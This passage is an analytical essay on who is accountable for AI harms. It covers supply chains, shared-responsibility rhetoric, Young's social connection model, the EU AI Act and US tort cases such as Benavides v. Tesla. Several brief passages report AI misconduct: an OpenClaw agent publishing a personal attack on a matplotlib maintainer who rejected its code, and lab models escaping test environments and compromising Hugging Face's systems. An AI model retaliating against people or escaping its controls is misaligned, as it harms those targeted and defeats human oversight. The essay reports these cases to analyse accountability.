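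Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it misdiagnoses a patient, its developers can say they expected some errors. If its accuracy in real clinics falls well below 94%, they can call that a bug. So the developers have an excuse whether or not the system performs as promised. The first excuse treats the error rate as a fact about the machine, but people decided that 94% was good enough, and they can explain and defend that decision even if nobody can explain the individual error.

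Ownership without liability is the most direct barrier to accountability. Technology companies defend their property rights in software while disclaiming responsibility for it in licences and terms of service. They also cite trade secrets when refusing independent audits of their systems. Cooper and colleagues describe a further tactic, "the human user as scapegoat", in which a company distracts from a product's confusing or misleading design by accusing people of misusing it. They cite Tesla's response to accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature as an example.

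Cooper and colleagues attribute these barriers to how companies and other institutions produce and use software, not to software itself. Their best evidence is research on fairness. When models treated some groups worse than others, many computer scientists worked on training methods that reduced the disparity, rather than calling it a bug or a mathematical necessity, and came to expect the same of their colleagues. So professions can change what they regard as unavoidable. The example is encouraging, but it concerns higher standards for future systems and doesn't show that anyone answered for the earlier discrimination.

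### "Nobody's fault" in the supply chain

In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe how networks of companies that supply one another with data, models, computing power and software can create a "nobody's fault" environment. Suppose the developer of the furniture retailer's chatbot updates the underlying model, and the chatbot starts to misstate the deadline for returns. The retailer may not know about the update or be able to reverse it. It blames the developer, who blames the way the retailer connected the model to its website. With few common standards and poor records, an outsider can't easily tell which of them is right, so a customer who has lost money goes from one support desk to the next.

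Secrecy makes this worse. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that suppliers often don't disclose the risks they know about, probably for commercial reasons, so the business using the system never learns of them.

Hopkins and colleagues base their account on an analysis of roles and market power, with a stylised example from health care. They convincingly describe how blame can vanish, but they do not measure how often it does. We also know little about how many companies contribute to a typical product. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started with 36 model developers and used automated searches to collect more than 13,000 public documents about links between organisations. They found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after removing those that rarely appeared. These include investors, regulators and competitors, so only a small fraction could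 have contributed to any one failure. Such a map can even weaken the excuse, because it helps investigators see who supplied what to whom.

A company's power can also make it hard to hold answerable. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, researchers found that AI supply chains are consolidating around a few very important providers. Even if authorities could easily identify such a company as the source of a harm, they might hesitate to punish it because it is "too big to fail".

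People who work in AI supply chains often don't think safety is their job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often saw the questions in responsible AI guidelines as outside their power, abilities or responsibility. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder explains that engineers might not know how their data was collected or what customers will do with their software. He compares this with how OpenAI responded when it was criticized for the low pay of workers who filtered traumatic material for ChatGPT. OpenAI disavowed accountability because a subcontractor employed the workers, much as Nike once did over sweatshops.

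Some of the engineers were probably right about the limits of their roles. A programmer who maintains one general-purpose component can't investigate every product that contains it. But if each engineer assumes that somebody earlier or later in the chain will ask the ethical questions, nobody may ask them. The way companies had divided the work was enough to lead the engineers to that view, even without a slogan about shared responsibility.

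### What the language adds

The problem of many hands would exist even if no company had ever called safety a shared responsibility. For the critics' argument to work, the language has to make the problem worse, and there are two fairly plausible ways it could. It could make the confusion about blame look as if nobody had arranged it, and it could extend responsibility to outsiders who had little control.

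Thompson's example of language that hides agents is the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001. The report listed a "failure of imagination", a failing anyone might have, among its main findings. It described bad management in phrases such as "information was not shared", so a reader can't tell who should have shared it. Thompson argued that this weakened the proposed reforms, because nobody can redesign a job without knowing which job went wrong. By contrast, the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 traced the immediate causes to "a series of identifiable mistakes". That disaster also involved several companies and a regulator, so it is possible to write specifically about a complicated failure.

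The September 11 commission was vague because its members came from both parties and needed to agree. One of its chairs later explained that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Companies and governments that draft a joint statement on AI also need everyone to sign, which may explain some of their vague language. Vague language has the same drawbacks for an investigator whatever the reason for it.

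Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains result from people's choices, even though they appear undesigned. This appearance, they say, has encouraged an assumption of "minimal responsibility" that suits the most powerful companies. A company's engineers decide whether to record each update to a model, and its lawyers decide whether to specify in the contract who must fix a fault. Calling the supply chain an inherently complex ecosystem makes these decisions easy to miss.

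Claims that outsiders share responsibility often start from a true account of the causes. *Democratic Responsibility*, a book that takes up Thompson's problem, discusses an article in *The Economist* that blamed the 2008 financial crisis on many people's poor decisions, including those of "hundreds of thousands of homeowners" who had borrowed too much. The book accepts this account of the causes but points out that if all Americans are responsible, nobody seems truly accountable. The SV Angel letter goes further by extending responsibility to people who merely share their hopes and concerns about AI, and who cause almost nothing that a model does.

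### Can accountability be impossible?

In *No One to Blame* (August 2026), Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues make the more radical claim that in some arrangements of companies, AI systems and institutions, no one could answer for a harm. In those cases, they argue, no amount of effort will produce accountability until the arrangement changes.

They searched the academic database Scopus, screened the 472 publications it returned, and followed citations to find more, which left them with 15 papers to analyse closely. They then reanalysed 27 interviews from their earlier project, with 13 technical, 7 legal and 7 "sociotechnical" experts on AI. From the papers and interviews, they drew up a list of 20 conditions that undermine accountability, in nine categories, and turned each into a question an auditor could ask. Finally, they applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people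 run on their own computers.

Their conditions include "blame deflection", in which companies and others use disclaimers, terms of service or product design to pass accountability to someone else. One engineer they interviewed imagined AI developers copying an aircraft maker that blames its supplier: "I am just using someone else's component." They also describe "discursive insulation", talk that presents AI as inevitable, too complex to govern or beyond human control. Shared-responsibility rhetoric is similar but milder, because it presents safety as achievable, though not by any one company alone.

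A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts, rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It used an identity that seemed human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who had set it up. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case, including a licence that disclaims liability for everyone who contributed to the software.

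Yet discursive insulation was one of the three conditions they did not find. Nobody in their sources argued that OpenClaw was too complex to govern, and it was still very hard to find anyone to answer for the attack. The interviews also give little evidence that such talk matters. The researchers marked 27 passages about it in the academic papers but only 4 in the interviews, though they warn that these numbers don't measure how common it is. They suggest practitioners may not notice the rhetoric or may take it for granted. Perhaps it also matters less than scholars think.

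Nguyen and colleagues write that some actors benefit from unaccountability and work to maintain it, a claim they take largely from earlier literature. It is plausible, since a company that can't be sued saves money, and one interviewee called the practice "accountability washing". But they did not find a company choosing vague language to avoid blame, and their interviews were not designed to find one.

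The word "impossible" also means less here than it first seems to. The researchers place their conditions on a scale, and better procedures or new laws would resolve most of them. At the far end is an AI system's inability to feel punishment or remorse, which is a problem only for people who want to punish the system. A computer science professor among the interviewees gave a sensible answer: "If a dog bites you, you are not going to sue the dog." You would sue its owner instead. The score of 17 out of 20 also deserves some caution, because the researchers chose an unusually autonomous system. One of the 17 conditions rests partly on nobody having taken legal action, which doesn't show that nobody could have.

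### Moving the duty to users

Companies can reach users more easily than any other outsiders. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (2025) that public debate has turned the harms of AI into questions of personal virtue. People criticise students for cheating with chatbots, and even discuss whether thanking one wastes energy, while companies encourage everyone to use AI more.

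Maitra and colleagues' best example is the line OpenAI put under ChatGPT's answers: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The advice is sound, but it makes the user responsible for checking. They cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time, and point out that chatbots give wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones. They also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the US Senate that the company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". Maitra and colleagues expect that if something goes wrong under that arrangement, people will blame the user's ethics before anyone examines the company's safeguards.

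They concede that users are sometimes responsible. Courts have rightly penalised lawyers who cited cases that an AI had invented, because lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file. Maitra and colleagues do not want to excuse individual misuse either, but they object to companies and governments that treat it as a reason to relax their own efforts.

Companies are not the only ones who shift the duty, and several of the examples Maitra and colleagues give have little to do with anything a company wrote. Their article opens with fans who attacked Taylor Swift over the alleged use of AI in a music video. Much of the worry about students cheating came from universities and journalists. Maitra and colleagues also claim that blaming individuals crowds out demands for political change, because public attention is limited. They base this claim on studies of how people talk about climate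 change, and it may not hold for AI, where many people seem able to criticize students and demand regulation at the same time.

Warnings are not always evasions, either, and a company that left them out would serve its users worse. A warning becomes a problem when it replaces a safeguard that only the company could provide. The court can fairly expect a lawyer to look up a case before citing it. Replika, an app that offers AI companions, warned its users that its AI was not equipped to give advice, but at the time of the article it had no effective system for checking their ages. A lonely thirteen-year-old who reads that warning can't be expected to keep herself off the app.

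## The case that AI safety is in fact a shared task

People who defend the language of shared responsibility can point out that AI companies can't provide every safeguard. An email provider can block a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it, and only governments can make every developer follow the same rules. On this view, a company that calls safety a shared task is describing the work accurately. People who hold this view can still accept that a company that sells AI companions can't rely on a thirteen-year-old to keep herself off its app.

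### Harm depends on where people use a model

Whether a model does harm depends largely on things its developer may never see, as the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be ordinary, perhaps a reminder about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not shown to the model writing the email. A developer could reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Email companies can do better, because they can scan messages and block known malicious web addresses.

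Propaganda raises the same difficulty. A propagandist could use even a model that never wrote anything false, by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think developers have bad incentives for some kinds of testing. Companies hire "red teams" to make a model misbehave, and are glad to find faults they can fix. But they would rather not learn that criminals could use the model in an automated hacking operation they have no way to prevent. If they released the model anyway, they would have to admit that they knew. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead such tests.

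Organisations that use AI can also protect people by adopting it slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that most organisations that predict things like criminal risk or child maltreatment still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. A major reason is safety, since complex models are harder to understand.

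Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the argument from context is strong for misuse and weaker for other failures. Sexual images of children are harmful in any context, so developers should make their models refuse to produce them. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to any blanket rule because some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product built on it or the place where people use it. The argument is weakest when a lab's own model gets out of a test environment, as happened at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, because the lab chose both the model and the context.

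Developers can also learn more about context than the phishing example suggests. A company that hosts a model can review hundreds of requests from one account, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far easier than judging each request by itself. They would require every host to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Models now often work for hours in a person's files and browser, which gives them access to much more context than they had when the two researchers wrote.

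Narayanan and Kapoor also do not use their argument to excuse developers. They say accountability would be fairly simple if safety were a property of models, because a company would be liable only when its guarantee failed. Because they believe it isn't, they call the question of responsibility "extremely messy". They think that developers should morally bear some of the costs of misuse, since they profit from good uses, but that the law has no tool to make them do so.

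### Why one lab can't slow down for everyone

A lab can adopt some safeguards on its own, but they put it at a disadvantage against its rivals. At a G7 summit in France in June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind warned that AI companies should not govern the most capable systems alone (Capacity, *Tech titans caution G7*, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei called for labs and countries to cooperate in pacing development, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026).

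Saeri and colleagues describe AI safety as a collective-action problem. A lab that slows down to invest in safety loses ground to its competitors, while the benefits go to society at large.

As an invented example, suppose two labs share a market worth $10 billion, and each can release its new model now or test it for three more months. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one releases now, it gets $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Each untested release also causes $6 billion of expected harm. The public bears $4 billion of this and each lab bears $1 billion, perhaps because customers lose trust in AI. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

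| | Lab B tests | Lab B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests | A gains 5, B gains 5, public loses 0 | A gains 1, B gains 7, public loses 4 |
| Lab A releases now | A gains 7, B gains 1, public loses 4 | A gains 3, B gains 3, public loses 8 |

Whatever lab B does, lab A gains $2 billion more by releasing now than by testing first, and the same is true for lab B. So both release and gain $3 billion each, although they would have gained $5 billion each if both had tested. Neither lab can fix this alone, but an agreement that both labs kept would fix it, as would a law requiring the tests.

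Making the labs pay for the harm would also solve the problem. If each lab had to cover the full $6 billion of harm from its own untested release, it would do better to test regardless of what its rival did, even without an agreement. Saeri and colleagues list liability among the tools that could correct these incentives, along with regulation, compulsory insurance and transparency rules. The collective-action argument is therefore a poor one against liability, at least for harms that a lab can afford to pay for.

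How far the argument excuses a lab depends on whether the lab can't slow down alone or would merely lose out by doing so. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), begins *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* by writing that no company, industry or government can meet the challenge alone. But he also writes that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it can't make safe enough, "as we have done before". If it has, a lab can slow down by itself at least some of the time, though its rivals may carry on.

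That justifies asking for common rules, but it does little to excuse any particular lab's carelessness. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic the day before Lehane's essay appeared. Franzen quotes him saying that "neither company is acting responsibly".

Lehane's proposals are more definite than his opening, and they show that a company can use the language of shared responsibility and still ask for binding duties on itself. He wants mandatory national rules for the handful of labs with the most capable systems, but not for startups and small developers. If a model got past another organisation's security controls without permission and reached its confidential data, the model's developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. Lehane admits that the leading labs largely set their own rules for the most serious risks,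 and he wants democratically accountable standards instead. In the meantime he suggests voluntary standards among labs, which have a precedent in the nuclear industry, where operators review one another's plants.

### Preparing for models that no single lab controls

Rules for a few labs would not be enough if other developers soon caught up. Lehane expects models from around the world to approach the abilities of today's best ones and become widely available, including open models that anyone can download. He borrows the term "defenders window" from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for the limited period in which the best models can help people repair critical systems before attackers have equally powerful tools. After that, much will depend on how well hospitals, banks and water companies can withstand an attack.

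In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life. AI's value to a country would then depend on how much benefit remains after the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. If Jackson is right, a country can't rely only on developers to prevent incidents. It also needs the ability to limit damage and recover from it, which is usually called resilience.

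Some tasks for outsiders are specific. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the hard parts of making a biological weapon are obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it, not finding information. In his essay, Lehane endorsed a California bill, AB 1864, that would require companies that make DNA to order to follow federal screening standards. These companies can refuse a dangerous order no matter which AI model, if any, helped the customer.

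Resilience can be expensive for people who had no part in creating the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that defences outside the model impose "a great cost on the rest of society". The AI industry could help pay for these defences. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes plans to put significant resources into cyber defence for important organisations that can't afford what large companies spend.

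Other appeals to resilience are much vaguer. An essay in the Small Wars Journal (2026) gives a role to political leaders, farmers, the armed forces, heads of household and many others, and compares their duty to what Winston Churchill asked of people in the Second World War. If someone uses a model to attack the power grid, it is hard to say what a head of household has failed to do.

A better way to divide duties is by what each party controls. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users to secure "the systems they control". This would spare users duties they can't carry out. But the document also describes an incident in which OpenAI's models, while being tested with reduced safeguards, escaped their controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face controlled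 its own security but had no say in how OpenAI ran the test.

### Young's duty without blame

The defenders' strongest philosophical support comes from Iris Marion Young's account of shared duty without shared blame. She called it the "social connection model" because the duty comes from contributing to an unjust structure. In her sense, a structure is unjust when it puts large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while benefiting others.

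Young contrasted this with the "liability model", which assigns responsibility to particular people whose voluntary acts caused a harm. That model separates wrongdoers from everyone else and treats the harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state. Young was more interested in cases where the normal state is itself the problem and most people who contribute to the harm are following accepted rules. Their duty is to organise with others to change the rules, so they can't fulfil it alone.

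The race between AI labs fits the social connection model fairly well. Each company follows the ordinary rules of commercial competition, but the combined result may still be dangerous. A furniture retailer's chatbot that leaks customers' addresses is a better case for liability, because the leak departs from normal service and investigators can ask who fell short.

The four criteria from Young's later work point to different parties for AI. The leading labs have the most power, since they decide what to build and when to release it. They and their investors are also privileged, because they gain a great deal from the present arrangement. The people AI is likely to harm have the strongest interest in change. Victims' interest in change is partly why Young thought that they share the duty too, and that sweatshop workers should organise with outside help. People who can easily act together,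 such as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, have collective ability.

In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Gunnemyr (2020) separates these four criteria, which guide what people should do, from Young's test of who has the duty to act, which is whether they participate in the unjust structure. He argues that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for having that duty. AI gives some reason to agree with him, since a government that has never bought an AI system may be far better placed to act than the millions of people who use a chatbot to write emails.

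On Young's account, a lab is still liable for its own wrongs, because she kept ordinary liability alongside the shared duty. Factory owners who break labour law often say that competition leaves them no choice, and AI labs say something similar. Young took this pressure seriously and pointed to the usual argument for state regulation, which is that rules binding every competitor protect decent employers from being undercut. But she didn't think the pressure entitled anyone to break the law in the meantime.

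Barry and Macdonald argue in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?* that liability may also extend further than Young thought. She holds a person liable only if the harm would have been absent or smaller without that person's act. They object that several people can be liable together even if nobody's contribution was necessary, as with the three managers' approvals.

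Barry and Macdonald give a broader account, in which a party can be liable if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm and avoided contributing to it without great sacrifice. They add that the party may also be responsible for learning more about the effects of its actions. This makes it harder for a developer to excuse itself by saying it didn't know how customers use its model, because it could have asked them. Their account seems to fit AI labs better than Young's does, because there are only a few leading labs and they know a lot about their own models, whereas a shopper is one of millions and knows little about the factory.

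A Dutch case shows how hard it can be to turn a shared duty into a specific one. In 2021 the Hague District Court ordered the oil company Shell to reduce its carbon emissions significantly, although Shell alone neither causes climate change nor can stop it. Bziuk's *Can business corporations be legally responsible for structural injustice?* (2025) argues that Young's model can explain the ruling. An appeal court cancelled the order in 2024. It accepted that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but found no sound basis for setting a percentage for one company.

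### What the experts think each party should do

A survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues gives a rough idea of how the shares might differ. The experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. To take part, each needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The survey ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

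The experts considered 24 kinds of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. For each risk, they rated how vulnerable and how responsible seven kinds of party were, including developers, deployers, users and members of the public affected by AI. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so as few as 34 people rated some risks.

Saeri and colleagues counted a result as consensus only if more than 60% of the experts gave the median score and at least 90% came within one point of it. The experts' high scores for developers of general-purpose models met this strict test for most risks. The experts rated users and the affected public as the most vulnerable parties, and one wrote that making the affected public responsible risked "reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability".

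The results are less clear for everyone in between. In one part of the paper, users have at most moderate responsibility, but in another, users, deployers and the companies that supply computing power have "moderate to high" responsibility for many risks. The experts also agreed less about the middle of the scale. Saeri and colleagues think more data would not settle the disagreement, because it is largely about values.

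The experts also estimated how much a joint effort could reduce the risks. They put the chance that competition between developers or states would lead to a catastrophe within five years at about 17% if companies and governments carried on as before, and about 7% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The fall was one of the largest for any risk, though a risk that starts high has more room to fall. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than most experts.

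Saeri and colleagues value having several parties each provide a layer of defence, but they warn that a responsibility shared by many can become "responsibility held by none". They also worry that developers and governments could fail together, because competition tempts developers to press for weaker rules. They want developers and governments to keep the primary responsibility while others add layers. This is a much better version of the shared-task view than one that gives everybody the same job.

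### Listing the jobs: cloud computing

Cloud companies have long divided security with their customers under a "shared responsibility model" like the one Microsoft uses for AI. Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which includes its buildings, its machines and the software that runs them. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes the customer's data, passwords and the settings that decide who can see what. The exact division depends on the product. A customer who rents a basic virtual machine must update the operating system, but Amazon does this for customers who buy a simple storage service.

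The model's great advantage is that customers can see which jobs are theirs before anything goes wrong. Its weakness is that the company that assigns the jobs can give customers work that a better design would make unnecessary. This became clear in 2019, when an intruder exploited a badly configured firewall and copied the American bank Capital One's data on roughly 106 million people from Amazon's cloud. The firewall was the bank's job, and a banking regulator fined the bank $80 million. But two US senators also asked for an investigation of Amazon, because a feature of its cloud had made this kind of attack easier. Amazon released a safer version of the feature within weeks.

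A list of each party's jobs also works best when those jobs stay separate, but with AI they often don't. For example, a developer's update can disrupt a retailer's chatbot.

### Dividing duties by law: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets out each party's duties in law. It distinguishes mainly between a system's "provider", who develops it or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and its deployer. For high-risk uses such as hiring, the provider must manage the risks, test the system and document how it works. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and watch for problems. These duties do not apply yet, but developers of general-purpose models must already give technical information to companies that build on those models.

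The Act's rules for the "value chain", the series of companies behind a product, cover changes in how a system is used. Suppose the furniture retailer starts using its customer-service chatbot to rank job applicants. The retailer has created a high-risk system, so it becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The company that supplied the chatbot no longer has those duties for this use, but it must share information and give the retailer reasonable technical help. This rule is sensible because it assigns the main duty to whoever made the decision that created the risk.

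The original supplier can avoid the duty to help, though, by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A retailer that ignored this would deserve some blame, but it would also have to document a system it didn't build and might not understand. The rules also have little effect on ordinary products. As long as the chatbot only answers questions about sofas, the Act requires little more than telling shoppers they are talking to a machine. If the chatbot leaked their addresses, shoppers would have to rely mainly on data-protection law.

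### Naming a person: Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Cloud contracts and the AI Act mostly give duties to organisations, whereas Britain's Senior Managers Regime gives them to named people. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission on banking standards complained that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. These are two of the excuses Dennis Thompson studied in government.

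Since 2016, British banks have had to name a senior manager for each key function, such as managing risk or running the computer systems. Regulators must approve the person, and a written statement sets out the manager's responsibilities. The bank must also keep a map of all these responsibilities, which makes gaps easier to find. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

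The regime can work even when a supplier is involved, because supervising the supplier can be part of a manager's job. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system built by another company in the same banking group, and many customers had trouble using their accounts for weeks. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise that supplier properly.

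Cases like this are rare. Regulators have to prove that the manager's steps were unreasonable. The government had planned to make managers prove that their steps were reasonable, but it dropped the plan before it took effect. Managers therefore have good reason to keep careful records of the steps they take, whether or not those steps make the bank safer.

A similar regime for AI could require each lab to name the person responsible for keeping models inside their test environments, which the White House Accord does not require. It would do little about competition between labs, because no manager at one company can answer for how fast another moves. But it could cover some of the gaps between a company and its suppliers, as long as someone was assigned to supervise the suppliers.

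## The case that the law assigns liability whatever companies say

A court can hold a company liable even if nobody recorded in advance who was responsible for what, as British banks must do for their managers. People who think shared-responsibility rhetoric hardly matters start from this point. Courts have long dealt with harms that have several causes, and they have rules for dividing the cost. Even if a company calls safety a joint task, a judge will still want to know what the company did, knew and sold.

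VandeHei and Allen (2026) suggest in *AI's existential legal crisis* that the American legal system may prove to be the most powerful regulator of AI. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, made a similar argument when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a security breach. The California Attorney General's Office wrote in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that AI companies "bear the responsibility" of developing models safely and lawfully, as any business does. Bonta also told reporters that he rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

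### How courts handle several causes

Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when a wooden wheel collapsed. Buick argued that it owed him nothing because it had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and sold the car to a dealer. In 1916 New York's highest court disagreed, because a reasonable inspection would have found the weak wheel and Buick knew that the dealer would resell the car.

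A defendant can't always escape liability by showing that the harm would have happened anyway. In a case decided by the Minnesota Supreme Court in 1920, a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire and then burned a man's property. The other fire might have done the damage by itself, but the court held that the railway was still liable if its fire was a substantial factor. A similar approach would cover the three managers who all approved a release that needed only two approvals.

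Sometimes nobody can tell which of two careless people did the damage. In a California case from 1948, two hunters fired towards a third man and a pellet hit him in the eye. The court made each hunter prove that the pellet wasn't his, and neither could, so both were liable. The same rule would help a customer caught between a retailer and a developer who blame each other, but only if both had been careless. Courts have applied the rule fairly narrowly.

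Industry practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court heard a case about two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. An AI lab that skipped an important test could not defend itself merely by showing that its rivals skipped it too.

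Lawyers remember these cases because the injured side won, so they show what courts can do but are poor evidence of how often an ordinary victim succeeds.

### Carelessness and defects

Suppose the furniture retailer's chatbot tells a customer that her new bookcase doesn't need to be fixed to the wall. The bookcase falls and breaks her arm. If she sued for negligence, the retailer's duty would be to take reasonable care over the advice it gave, and it might have breached that duty if it never tested the chatbot on safety questions. She would also have to show that she would have fixed the bookcase to the wall if the chatbot had told her to, that this sort of accident was foreseeable, and that she suffered a loss the law recognises, such as medical bills and pain.

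Most of the argument is usually about what counts as reasonable care. In a later case Hand gave a formula for this, under which a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. If a $50,000 test would remove a 1% chance of a $10 million injury, then P × L is $100,000 and skipping the test is careless. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, and for a new AI model any estimate of P may be little better than a guess.

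In principle, product liability lets a victim win without proving carelessness. She has to show that a product was defective and that the defect injured her. A product can be defective because it differs from its intended design, has an unsafe design, or lacks an adequate warning. For design and warning defects, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm, which makes the claim similar to one for negligence.

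A manufacturer can be liable even after someone else has changed its product. In August 2026, Rabb reported in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* that a Florida appeals court had upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded. The ruling offers little reassurance to AI developers whose customers adapt their models.

American courts developed these rules for physical goods, so it matters whether a chatbot counts as a product. VandeHei and Allen write that courts are treating chatbots as products rather than speech. They also think AI companies probably can't use Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, because the chatbot itself produces the text.

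Under comparative fault, a jury also considers the injured customer's own behaviour. It gives each party a percentage of the blame and reduces her award by her share. If the retailer had told customers to check the chatbot's advice against the assembly manual, a jury might assign her 20% of the blame for not checking, and she would lose a fifth of her damages. In many American states she would get nothing if her share were more than half. So a warning that makes users responsible for checking can save a company money, even if it doesn't remove the company's liability.

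### Who bears the share of someone who can't pay

The percentages set each party's share of the fault, but what the victim can collect from each one depends on another rule. Under several liability, each wrongdoer pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any one of them, and that party can then try to recover the others' shares.

Suppose someone follows a chatbot's instructions and injures a passer-by, whose damages are $10 million. The jury assigns 30% of the fault to the lab that built the model, 50% to the company that deployed it and 20% to the user. The deployer is insolvent and the user has no money. The passer-by collects $3 million from the lab under several liability and $10 million under joint and several liability, so the rule determines whether the victim or the lab bears the remaining $7 million.

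Suppose the jury would have assigned 50% to the lab and 30% to the deployer, but swapped those shares because of talk about shared responsibility. The passer-by would then collect $2 million less under several liability, but the same amount under joint and several liability, because she could still collect the full $10 million from the lab.

Many American states mix the two rules. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and several liability to pain and suffering. Iowa does the same when the defendant has at least 50% of the fault, and otherwise applies several liability to all losses. The table assumes that $6 million of the passer-by's loss is economic and $4 million is pain and suffering.

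| Rule | Victim collects if the lab has 50% | Victim collects if the lab has 30% | Cost of the talk to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Joint and several | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| California's mixture | $8 million | $7.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Iowa's mixture | $8 million | $3 million | $5 million |

The claim that liability doesn't depend on what companies say is therefore right under full joint and several liability, at least while the lab has some fault and enough money to pay, but wrong under the other rules if talk of shared responsibility can change the percentages of fault a jury assigns. Those percentages matter most under a threshold like Iowa's, where a small shift across the threshold can change what a defendant owes by millions of dollars. Since the 1980s many states have restricted joint and several liability,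 mostly to protect wealthy defendants from paying for other people's faults.

That concern is reasonable, because it seems unfair to make a lab pay $10 million when a jury thinks it was 30% to blame. But leaving a blameless passer-by with $7 million in losses also seems unfair, and the lab could at least have chosen its customers or required them to carry insurance.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case shows how the division works. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

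Tesla blamed the driver, and its instructions told drivers to stay attentive. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned most of the fault to McGee but 33% to Tesla. According to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

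Full compensation for the victims was therefore about $130 million. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla owed only its third of that. But Tesla's argument about shared blame could not reduce the punitive damages, which punish a defendant's own conduct and made up more than 80% of the total it owed.

The trial court let the award stand, and Tesla appealed. In July 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, and the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. If the limit applied to Tesla's $43 million in compensation, the total would fall to about $172 million. The appeal was still undecided that month.

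Uthmeier sometimes opposes technology companies in court. In June he had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on claims that include product liability, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. A state can consistently want AI companies to be liable and also want to limit punitive damages. But the two positions show that how much a jury's finding costs a company depends partly on when officials choose to intervene.

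### Europe's new product rules

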